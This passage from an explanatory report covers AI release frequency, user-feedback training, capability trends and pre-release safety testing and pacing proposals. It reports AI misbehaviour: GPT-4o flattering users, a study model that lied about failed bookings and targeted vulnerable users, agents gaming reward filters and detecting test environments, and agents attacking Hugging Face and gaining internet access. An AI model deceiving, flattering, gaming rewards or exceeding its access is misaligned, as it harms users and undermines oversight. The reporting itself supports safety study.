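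An AI model had also judged which problems were fixed, and on real conversations its judgments agreed poorly with those of human reviewers. Agreement was much better on answers in which the researchers had planted errors. Feedback helped there too, raising the larger model's success rate from 86% to 96% and the smaller one's from 43% to 78%. So feedback can help a model repair a particular answer, but the experiment didn't test whether training on those repairs improves its later answers. Many complaints also shouldn't affect other people's answers. Only 48% applied to everyone asking the same question, while others were personal, such as a request for a vegan version of a pasta recipe.

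### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

User feedback both caused and exposed a fault in OpenAI's GPT-4o. On April 24, 2025, the company began releasing an update to the model, then the default in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. Three days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, involving ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and the use of newer data, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had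 looked beneficial by itself, so the ratings may not have been the only cause.

OpenAI's tests before release had generally looked good, but none of them specifically measured sycophancy. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users, and later said this was the wrong decision. The A/B test was a weak check on sycophancy because its measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the training had rewarded, so a flattering model could do well in both training and the test.

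The release reached all users on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early use and feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Feedback therefore took about three days to lead to the first correction and five to lead to the full withdrawal.

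OpenAI could act that quickly because it had an older version to go back to. Building a version with the intended improvements but without the flattery was slower, and the company was still testing fixes when it published its first account.

### Manipulation learned from approval

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) warned in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training on user feedback could teach models worse behavior than flattery. They trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one scenario, the model had to book travel with a tool that returned an error. Users disliked hearing about the error and couldn't see it, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In therapy-style conversations, it learned to encourage drug use and violence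 when users rewarded that.

The model could also single out vulnerable people. In a version of the therapy experiment, only 2% of the simulated users approved of harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize them from details about their character and gave the other 98% appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language didn't change, since those tests weren't designed to include the details that set off the harmful behavior.

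Common safeguards had limited success. Adding safety examples to the training data did little, even when they made up three-quarters of it. When another AI model filtered out harmful conversations, the travel assistant stopped lying about bookings but began talking users out of making them. Cursor's agent later exploited a filter in a similar way by issuing broken commands. In both cases the developers removed certain bad behavior from the training data, and the model learned another way to avoid a low reward.

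The main weakness of this study is its simulated users. The researchers designed them to reward harmful behavior and acknowledged that some scenarios were unrealistic. Real products have since shown the milder problems the study warned about. GPT-4o became more flattering, Meta's assistant said goodbye too often, and Cursor's agent avoided risky edits. None of these companies reported a model that targeted vulnerable users, but this is only modest reassurance because they mostly published averages, which could easily hide harm to 2% of people.

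### User data or tasks that a computer can check

Developers can also train models on tasks that a computer can check. For Composer 2.5, Cursor created 25 times as many artificial tasks as it had for Composer 2. In one kind, an agent removes a feature from a working program, and the model has to rebuild it. The program's tests determine the reward. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 placed third on several independent coding benchmarks, behind Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

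These tasks produce far more information per attempt than users do. Meta's heart predictor learned from 100,000 replies with hearts, which would take about 100 million replies to collect at one heart per 1,000. A program's tests give a result every time. A model can also attempt the same task repeatedly, which methods such as GRPO require because they compare several answers to one question. A user normally reacts to a single answer, so the open-source imitation of Cursor's system described in RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* had to use a different training method. It also lacked enough real users, so an AI model scored the code instead.

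AI developers can improve code suggestions without feedback from users, even though users react to these suggestions constantly. GitHub refined Copilot's edit suggestions with an automatic grader, which let it train on much more code than people had labelled.

The best argument for user data is that a test can confirm that a feature works but not that anyone wanted it. Jackson and colleagues point out that it is much easier to simulate a programmer's computer than the programmer. Cursor also found that creating many artificial tasks led to unexpected reward gaming. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano explains that a model can sometimes detect a fake environment and will try tricks there that it doesn't use in the real product.

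Real use can also reveal needs that nobody thought to test. After the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI acknowledged that many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier. Simulated users are a possible compromise, though they can include only the needs their designers know about. *UserRL* (2025) trained agents with simulated users in eight environments, and the improvements carried over to real users in some evaluations.

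None of these studies trained the same model on user data and on checkable tasks with equal computing power, so the two can't be compared directly. The results so far suggest that checkable tasks improve general ability more, since training on user data has mostly improved tone, personalization and timing. User data may be most valuable for deciding which tasks to create. If logs show that an agent often fails at a certain kind of database repair, its developer can build thousands of similar problems with automatic tests. Learning of the failure a few weeks late would delay that work by a few weeks, but the training itself wouldn't depend on how quickly users respond.

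## Whether AI capability has grown faster as releases became more frequent

The timing of capability gains doesn't fit well with the idea that more frequent releases speed up progress by providing faster feedback. Progress sped up in 2024, before most of the increase in releases, and then kept a nearly constant pace until mid-2026. Scores from autumn 2026 suggest a second acceleration, but new records had not become more frequent by then.

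### How the Epoch Capabilities Index is built

Most benchmarks are useful for only a few years, because a test that early models fail completely may be one that later models pass almost perfectly. To compare models across a longer period, Epoch AI borrowed a method from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who took different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

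expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model scores 50% on average when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. A benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores change around that point. For example, the programming test WeirdML and the puzzle test ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model with a capability of 140 should get 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. A model at 150 should get 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI.

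Epoch AI uses benchmark scores to estimate every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope together. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so the size of a point is arbitrary, but a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

Scores can change when Epoch AI adds new results. Lee put Astra at 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, while Epoch AI's newsletter of November 11, 2026 put it at 169. A single score also hides differences between subjects. Lee gave Astra 170 for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 led with 167.

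### When progress changed pace

The best score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models in September 2024, according to Epoch AI. Models without this kind of reasoning had improved by 6 points a year. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, dated the acceleration to April 2024 and estimated it at 90%. It included models from before 2023, which the newer analysis left out. Neither date is exact, because looking for a single breakpoint reduces a gradual change to one date, as Epoch AI acknowledges.

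Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) checked for acceleration on four measures. Progress sped up with reasoning models on three of them: the index, a set of mathematics tests, and METR's time horizon. It did not speed up on the fourth, WeirdML, though that measure had only about a year of data from before the change.

METR's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that an AI agent completes with a 50% success rate. The post *METR Time Horizons* argues that it has been growing tenfold a year, or doubling about every 3.6 months. Epoch AI's index implies a similar rate. When the index launched, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon, so 14 points a year would be 2.8 doublings, or a sevenfold increase.

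The tenfold figure is uncertain because METR has few tasks long enough to challenge the best models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. If an agent succeeds on half of 31 tasks, the 95% margin of error is still about ±18 percentage points. Discussion of the post also raised the possibility that noise had inflated recent estimates, because the task lengths agents complete 50% and 80% of the time had stopped rising together.

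Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen more sharply. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the benchmark, which tests agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025, and Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

Even this rise doesn't require progress to have accelerated. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, going from 2.5% to 41.3% takes about 16 index points. At 14 points a year, that is a little over a year, which is about how long the rise took. The Remote Labor Index may have a different slope, but the example shows how steady progress can produce a sudden jump in a percentage. High scores also don't mean that a model's work would meet an employer's standard. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested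 six models on Epoch AI's own work, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, and none met the organization's standard for staff.

Anthropic and OpenAI kept shortening the time between releases from 2024 to mid-2026. If that had made models improve faster, the index should have curved upward over the same period, but Epoch AI found that a straight line fit well. A straight line could also result if progress was becoming harder and shorter cycles made up for it, so the trend alone can't rule out a benefit.

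### Gain per release and gain per year

Release frequency is only half of the calculation:

gain per year = releases per year × average gain per release

A developer that makes four releases a year, each adding 4 points, gains 16 points. If it switches to eight releases that add 2 points each, it still gains 16. Customers get a new model twice as often, but the model they have at the end of the year is no better than it would have been with four releases.

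Something close to this happened after GPT-5. The table uses Epoch AI's scores for every reasoning model that set a record.

| Period | New records | Days between records | Gain per record | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (September 2024) to GPT-5 (August 2025) | 5 | 66 | 2.7 | 15 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 7 | 44 | 1.8 | 15 |

New records came 50% more often in the second period, but each improvement was about a third smaller. If that period ended with GPT-5.5 Pro, in April 2026, the yearly gain would rise to 16.5 points, so progress may have accelerated slightly.

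More frequent releases can also make progress look faster than it is. Suppose a developer's private models improve steadily by 14 points a year, and it releases the latest one every 180 days. The public model is 90 days old on average, so it trails the private one by an average of 3.5 points. Releasing every 45 days reduces that gap to 0.9 points. The switch produces a one-time gain of 2.6 points, which someone measuring the best public model that year could mistake for faster research. Epoch AI checked for this kind of error by drawing straight lines between records and using the daily values, and its main conclusions held.

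The scores from autumn 2026 are harder to explain this way. Epoch AI's November newsletter gave Fable 5.2 a score of 174. The trend predicted 168, and 174 was the top of its 90% range, which started at 164. From Fable 5 in June to Fable 5.2 in November, the record rose by 11.5 points, a rate of about 27 a year. Some of this rise may come from rescoring. If the three-point revision to Astra's score applied to the whole scale, the rate would be about 20 a year.

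Both rates are well above 14. But only three models set records in those five months (Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2), an average of 51 days apart, so any speedup came from larger improvements rather than more frequent records.

### Mollick's conjecture

Mollick (2026) conjectured that developers whose AI helps build AI should release faster, and the release counts from SwiftAlerts fit this. SwiftAlerts also took this to mean that developers without this advantage should fall behind. That prediction can be tested by comparing the Epoch AI scores of each developer's best public model as of August 13 in two successive years.

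| Developer | Best score, 2025 | Best score, 2026 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 144.4 | 162.5 | 18.0 |
| OpenAI | 150.0 | 161.7 | 11.7 |
| Google | 145.8 | 157.1 | 11.3 |
| xAI | 146.9 | 156.2 | 9.2 |
| Meta | 133.0 | 155.2 | 22.1 |
| DeepSeek | 142.0 | 155.2 | 13.2 |
| Alibaba | 144.8 | 156.4 | 11.7 |
| Moonshot AI | 140.6 | 157.3 | 16.8 |

Anthropic fits the conjecture well, since it released models more often and gained 18 points. OpenAI also released models more often, but gained no more than Alibaba. The dates put OpenAI at a disadvantage, because the year begins just after it launched GPT-5 and ends three weeks before it launched GPT-6 Astra. Google gained almost as much as OpenAI with fewer major releases.

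Meta gained the most despite having no releases in SwiftAlerts' latest annual count. It was recovering from the weak Llama 4 models, so its gain provides little evidence about self-improvement. The other five developers trailed the leading model by an average of 6.0 points in both years. xAI fell further behind, while Moonshot AI caught up considerably. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out 133 days, or a little over four months, after the first American model with a higher score. Epoch AI had previously found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and never by less than four.

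So the two developers with faster releases had not pulled ahead of other developers by August 2026. They may have since, given the autumn scores and METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. But Google has also kept improving. In November, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on its test of 206 professional tasks, but called Google's Gemini 4 Neon an impressive improvement.

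Leaders could be further ahead than public scores show. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* points out that outsiders could not independently evaluate Claude Mythos 5 because Anthropic did not release it to the public. Followers can also learn from leaders' published methods and models, which would keep the gap small even if AI were helping the leaders a great deal.

### Rival explanations

Steady growth in computing power helps explain why progress continued, but not why it sped up in 2024. Part of what changed that year was how developers used computing power. Epoch AI notes that within a few months, developers began giving models more computing power to work through each problem, used more reinforcement learning in post-training, and trained models to write out their reasoning. Because these changes came together, the trend doesn't show how much each one contributed.

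Some of the resulting speed could be temporary. If reinforcement learning initially used 1% as much compute as training the base model, a developer could increase it a hundredfold while only doubling total training compute. Another hundredfold increase would make the total about 50 times as large. But the index showed no sign of slowing by November 2026, more than two years after the first reasoning models.

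Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks fits the pattern of results fairly well. The three measures that showed acceleration mainly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers automatically. WeirdML also involves programming, but it allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in training. The Remote Labor Index suggests that progress extends to work that people have to judge, but it began in October 2025, too late to show whether progress on such work sped up in 2024.

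Training on human preferences is a poor explanation for the change. The discussion *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* rejects it because the dates don't fit, and OpenAI was already selling models trained this way in 2022.

AI-assisted research also came too late to explain the acceleration of 2024. By Anthropic's own account, its staff in 2023–25 used chatbots for parts of their work, such as writing short pieces of code. AI assistance explains late 2026 much better, when METR tentatively attributed most of Anthropic's acceleration to it.

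Faster progress could also cause more frequent releases, because it gives a developer more to release. Suppose a company releases a model whenever its best private version is 3 points ahead of its public one. If its models improve by 14 points a year, it releases one every 78 days. If research doubles in speed, it releases one every 39 days, even if customers' feedback contributes nothing. This could explain some of the increase in releases, but it doesn't explain why the intervals between records became shorter after GPT-5, when the yearly gain barely changed and companies set records with smaller improvements.

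Developers also choose when to release a finished model. Latent Space's *Claude Fable/Mythos 5.1* describes a month of self-imposed pacing by OpenAI before the run-up to Astra's launch. A study based on release dates would count that month as slower progress, whatever OpenAI's researchers achieved during it.

### Progress in models without public users

Some models have become highly capable without having any customers. In Epoch AI's older data, Google's GLaM and Microsoft and NVIDIA's Megatron-Turing NLG scored 109 and 110 around the start of 2022, and neither was released. InstructGPT, which OpenAI's customers were using by then, scored 105, though the uncertainty ranges overlap.

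The mathematical results of late 2026 are stronger evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model had helped solve long-standing open problems before it launched. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) describes how an internal Claude model, without human input, found the core of a method that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain logic problems take to solve. In December, another internal Anthropic model settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* from Matemáticas y sus fronteras.

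These internal models had no customers, so customer feedback on them can't have produced their abilities. Earlier products may still have contributed data, revenue or ideas for training tasks. Mathematics is also an unusually favorable case, because a computer can check a formal proof without waiting for user feedback. The proofs therefore show that a developer can make a more capable model without deploying it publicly. They don't show that the developer could do equally well in every field, or without ever having had customers.

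### A study that could separate the causes

*DiffusionGemma breaks 1,000 tokens/second* reports that Anthropic removed access to Fable and Mythos for all users in June 2026, after the US government intervened. This was close to an unplanned test of the value of public use. Fable 5 returned on July 1, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. It had launched on June 9, so it was unavailable for at most 22 of the 84 days before Fable 5.1 replaced it.

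Fable 5.1 scored less than 2 points above Fable 5, while Fable 5.2 scored 7 to 10 points above Fable 5.1, depending on the adjustment for rescoring. The smaller gain followed the interruption. But this is only one pair of releases, and the larger gain could have come from more computing power, better research or a project that began long before June.

A controlled experiment would start with many copies of one small model. Researchers would randomly assign each copy to receive user feedback after one day or 90 days, to train on many checkable tasks or few, and to use the standard amount of computing power or twice as much, for eight combinations in all. All copies would follow the same release schedule and receive the same number of user responses, so that copies with faster feedback didn't also get more data.

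The experiment would have to last several development cycles. If the copies with faster feedback led by 2 points after the first cycle and by 12 after the sixth, faster feedback would have sped up progress. If the lead stayed at 2 points, the benefit would have been a one-time gain. The tests would need to include work that only people can judge, since tasks that can be checked automatically might otherwise look more valuable than they are.

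The number of copies needed depends on how noisy the scores are. Epoch AI's range for Fable 5 implies a standard deviation of about 2 points. With that much noise, detecting a one-point effect of faster feedback would take about 63 copies with each delay, or roughly 16 for each of the eight combinations. Giving every copy the same tests would cancel some of the noise, so fewer copies would be needed. Including AI-assisted research would be harder because it would require separate teams of researchers, some with AI agents and some without. Even 128 small models might be affordable, but a large developer would still have to repeat the most important comparison on a leading model to learn whether the result holds there.

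## What shorter cycles have done to testing before release

Shorter development cycles have probably left less time to test each model, though the evidence comes mainly from one news report in 2025. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began adding delays. These affect different steps, and some don't slow the research that produces the next model.

### From months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time staff and outside groups had to safety-test new models from months to days, and had given them fewer resources. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4.

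When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the report, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated rules on severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework*. Under it, OpenAI doesn't release a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches the "Critical" level also needs safeguards during development. The framework sets a standard for the results of testing but doesn't specify how long testing must last.

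More automation under the framework might also shorten testing. According to AINews, OpenAI was expanding its automated tests because updates had become more frequent and depended less on major new training runs. Experts would still examine some risks in depth.

This defense is reasonable up to a point. OpenAI built several models on GPT-4o, so testers didn't have to start from scratch each time. But those models gained important new abilities in post-training, and new abilities can bring new risks. Automated tests also detect only the kinds of faults that someone has thought of. Two weeks after the Financial Times report, OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o without having tested it for flattery.

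The comparison with GPT-4 probably exaggerates the cut, because OpenAI was still post-training GPT-4 during those six months. Testers didn't have a finished model for the whole period.

### Testing times in 2026

Public dates for 2026 models mostly show when staff and customers got access, which gives only a rough idea of how long evaluators had. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview 42 days after its staff began using it. The company had also tested snapshots during training, so its own testing may have lasted longer, while an outside group could have had much less time. OpenAI had at least 27 days to study Astra's hacking ability, from August 7, when it restricted research on the model, to the launch on September 3.

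Both periods are longer than the "days" of 2025 and far shorter than GPT-4's six months. The shortest test was the 24-hour review Anthropic gave Mythos Preview before opening it to staff.

A company can release models often and still test each one for a long time. If Anthropic tested every model for 180 days and released one every 69 days, it would have an average of 2.6 models in testing at once, by Little's law (180 ÷ 69). It would need more evaluators and computing power, and customers would wait longer for each model.

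### Published evaluations arrive after the next model

Independent researchers keep testing models after release, but by the time they publish, the developer has usually released a newer model. *When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) examined 1,845 publications that compared language models with each other or with a standard such as human performance. Most were journal articles, and many concerned medicine. For each publication, Gabashvili identified the newest model tested and checked whether its developer had since released a successor.

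| Year | Publications | Median age of newest model tested | Published after a successor's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 190 | 246 days | 69% |
| 2024 | 497 | 482 days | 90% |
| 2025 | 426 | 557 days | 92% |
| 2026, to November 28 | 732 | 531 days | 97% |

The last column covers only models with an identifiable successor. For all four years together, the figure is 91%. The typical model was slightly younger in 2026 than in 2025, but an even larger share had successors.

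The low figure for 2023 is partly unavoidable, because few suitable models were old enough by then to have been replaced. Gabashvili found most of the earlier publications through existing reviews and most of the later ones through new searches, so the trend is less certain than the high overall level. Gabashvili also cites a separate analysis of 5,343 medical publications, which found that newer releases were available for 94% of them.

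Most of the delay comes before peer review. Gabashvili had usable submission and successor dates for 538 journal articles. A successor had appeared before publication for 494 of them, and for 398 of those (80.6%) it was already out when the journal received the manuscript. If journals had published every article on the day it arrived, the share with a successor already out would have fallen only from 92% to 74%.

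The typical model was 299 days old at submission, and the journal took another 137 days. At the pace of Anthropic's Fable releases, about four new models would come out in 299 days. Researchers may have started with an older model, waited for ethical approval, taken a long time to write, or tried another journal first, but the dates don't show how much each contributed. After adjustment for other differences, studies that used human judges or complex tests didn't have significantly older models at submission, but Gabashvili could classify the type of judge in only 40% of cases.

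Models tested in preprints were about 109 days younger than those tested in journal submissions, though this difference was no longer significant in a more detailed analysis. Gabashvili recommends releasing results before formal publication, along with the exact model version, the test date and the code. Other researchers could then repeat the test on the model's successor.

An evaluation remains correct about the model it tested after a newer one appears. If a 2024 model missed a third of skin cancers in a fair test, that is still true of the 2024 model, and some clinics may still be using it. But the study can't show whether the successor misses them too. Gabashvili makes the same distinction, and counts a successor without assuming that it performs better on the task studied.

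### The case for gradual release

Testing can't anticipate everything people will do with a model. OpenAI has long favored releasing models in stages and learning from their use, an approach it calls iterative deployment. For example, OpenAI fully recognized how many people relied on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice only after the GPT-4o incident.

Real use can also reveal rare faults because it involves many more conversations than testing before release. Suppose a fault occurs once in 100,000 conversations. Evaluators who read 5,000 conversations have about a 5% chance of seeing it. If the developer has 100 million conversations a day and uses the new model for 1% of them, the fault will occur about ten times on the first day. A full release would produce about 1,000 cases a day, so a limited release lets the developer find the fault while it affects fewer people.

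The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel applies the argument to alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), he argues that developers would make better progress on alignment if the public used their strongest models.

Feedback from use may also make models more capable. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) quotes Tom Reed's argument that, outside programming, most of the data needed for superintelligence will come only from deploying AI throughout the economy. A developer that releases a model early for safety reasons may therefore also gain commercially, which is a reason to ask what it expects to learn from the release.

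Gradual release works much less well when the harm is permanent. OpenAI could withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o within days. But if criminals use a new model to steal medical records, they will still have the records after the developer withdraws it. A developer also can't recall a model whose weights people have downloaded. VandeHei and Allen (2026) note in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that safety advocates worry about downloadable models for this reason, and because users can customize them in ways that leave few safeguards.

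Releasing a model to a small group first doesn't rule out a serious attack if one attacker is enough to carry it out. Suppose 100 of a service's users would carry out such an attack with the new model. If the developer gives it to a random 1% of users, the chance that at least one of the 100 gets it is still 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Choosing the first users carefully offers much better protection than limiting their number.

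In a June 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared AI models to cars, airplanes and drugs, which can kill many people if companies design them badly. He argued that the most advanced models should have to go through technical testing, as airplanes do under the US Federal Aviation Administration.

### The delays of 2026

By March, Anthropic had discovered that Mythos Preview could hack at the level of a national government, according to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026). In April, it released the model only to selected partners, under the name Project Glasswing, which gave them time to fix weaknesses in their software before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public 63 days later.

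In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. In a statement quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*, the company said it had used the time to strengthen its research environments, test their defenses and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run remained on hold while it tried smaller ones. Many other jobs also stayed paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

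The pause followed a cyberattack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI denied that its new safeguards were a direct reaction to the attack, but admitted that the attack had made them more urgent (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had also rated Astra, which wasn't involved in the attack, a "Critical" cybersecurity risk. The new monitoring needs about 20% as much computing power as the models it covers, according to SmarterX, so some of the cost will continue after the pause.

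OpenAI again stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says that by November the company required one review before a model moved from research to staff use and another before release.

Anthropic announced further delays on November 30, moving the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It also postponed the full internal deployment of one model and paused general releases of new frontier models. Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the pre-training delay and that the delay had helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

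Outside checks were still mostly voluntary. The leading developers signed an accord at the White House on September 29, and on December 3 the White House said that six of them had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. An auditor could check whether a company had followed its own testing rules, something outsiders usually can't do. But eleven weeks after Amodei first called for a slowdown, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement.

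### A wait before AI helps build its successor

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed that US law limit how quickly one model can help build the next. After training a significantly more capable model, a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build another. Amodei wants to prevent a runaway process in which each model produces a better successor faster than people can check it. He opposes a general pause in AI development, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

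Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. During the wait, staff can use the new model for safety and security work, but not for research on making AI more capable (Parekh, 2026, *Dario's ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*).

A 60-day wait costs a developer less than 60 days of research, because its staff can keep using the previous model:

days lost = length of wait × (1 − research speed with old model ÷ research speed with new model)

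If the new model would make research 20% faster, a 60-day wait sets research back 10 days and a 14-day wait sets it back about two. If the model would double the speed of research, the delays are 30 days and seven days. Waiting therefore delays research most when the new model is a large improvement, which is when a runaway process would be most likely.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group, to estimate the total effect of a waiting period before each new AI model is used internally. In the forecast, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain a year or two.

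These estimates depend on uncertain assumptions. ronbodkin used a related model but assumed that AI would be slower to learn which research results matter in practice. That change alone moved the forecast date for AI that outperforms top experts from June 2027 to February 2029, a much larger shift than either waiting period causes.

Some critics think the proposal is far too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days inadequate. Häggström assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude would be needed after AI starts to improve itself. Even if each generation were delayed by the full 14 days, the total delay would be only 84 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development,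 and therefore probably an agreement with China.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, says the plan goes too far. He called it "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competition. In his view, big developers can absorb the fixed costs of testing and audits, but companies with many small custom models can't. A $10 million compliance bill would be 0.025% of OpenAI's $40 billion annualized revenue, but 10% of revenue for a company that brings in $100 million.

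That is a serious objection to expensive audits, but a weaker one to the waiting period. Parekh reports that Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so most makers of small custom models should be exempt. The wait would begin only after a significant advance in capability, so it would probably hold back the leaders more than the companies behind them. Much would depend on which companies lawmakers chose to cover, since a new company trying to reach the frontier would face the same audits as its much richer rivals.

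A fixed testing period is easy to enforce but may not match the risk. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that pacing means giving developers "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards. That could take a week for one model and a year for another. But someone has to decide when a model has met the standard, and a developer under commercial pressure has a reason to decide early.

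### Which feedback each delay slows

Delaying a public release doesn't necessarily slow AI research. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview every day while the public waited for a model of its class. Delaying internal deployment, however, slows AI's contribution to research without requiring customers to wait.

| Step delayed | Example | Feedback it slows | What can continue |
|---|---|---|---|
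| Public release | Mythos Preview, April to June 2026 | Reports from ordinary users | Staff use and research on the next model |
| Internal use for research | Anthropic's 14-day wait | The new model's help with its successor | Safety tests and research with older models |
| Training | OpenAI's August pause | Results from the paused training runs | Use of finished models |

Rules that cover only public release can therefore leave out the faster loop. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to the company's released models, but it applies to internal models only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around human oversight.

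annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a rule for internal use. A developer would send an auditor a digital fingerprint of a model's exact weights, then use that version only for safety testing for at least 10 days, possibly rising to 90. Training could continue in the meantime. annawang decided against blocking training as well, because developers would then have a reason to submit fewer versions for testing.

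Patel would combine the two kinds of delay by barring any model from helping to build its successor until the public had been able to use it for at least 90 days. The rule would slow AI-assisted research and give users more time to find faults in each model. AdamYedidia (2026) summarizes the reasoning in *Dwarkesh on public model release*: if a developer can't make a model safe enough for the public, it certainly shouldn't trust the model to build a more powerful one.

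Many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, according to reporting that VandeHei and Allen cite. Patel's rule would bar those models from research on their successors. It would also give a developer a strong new reason to release a model it had doubts about, because its next model would depend on that release.
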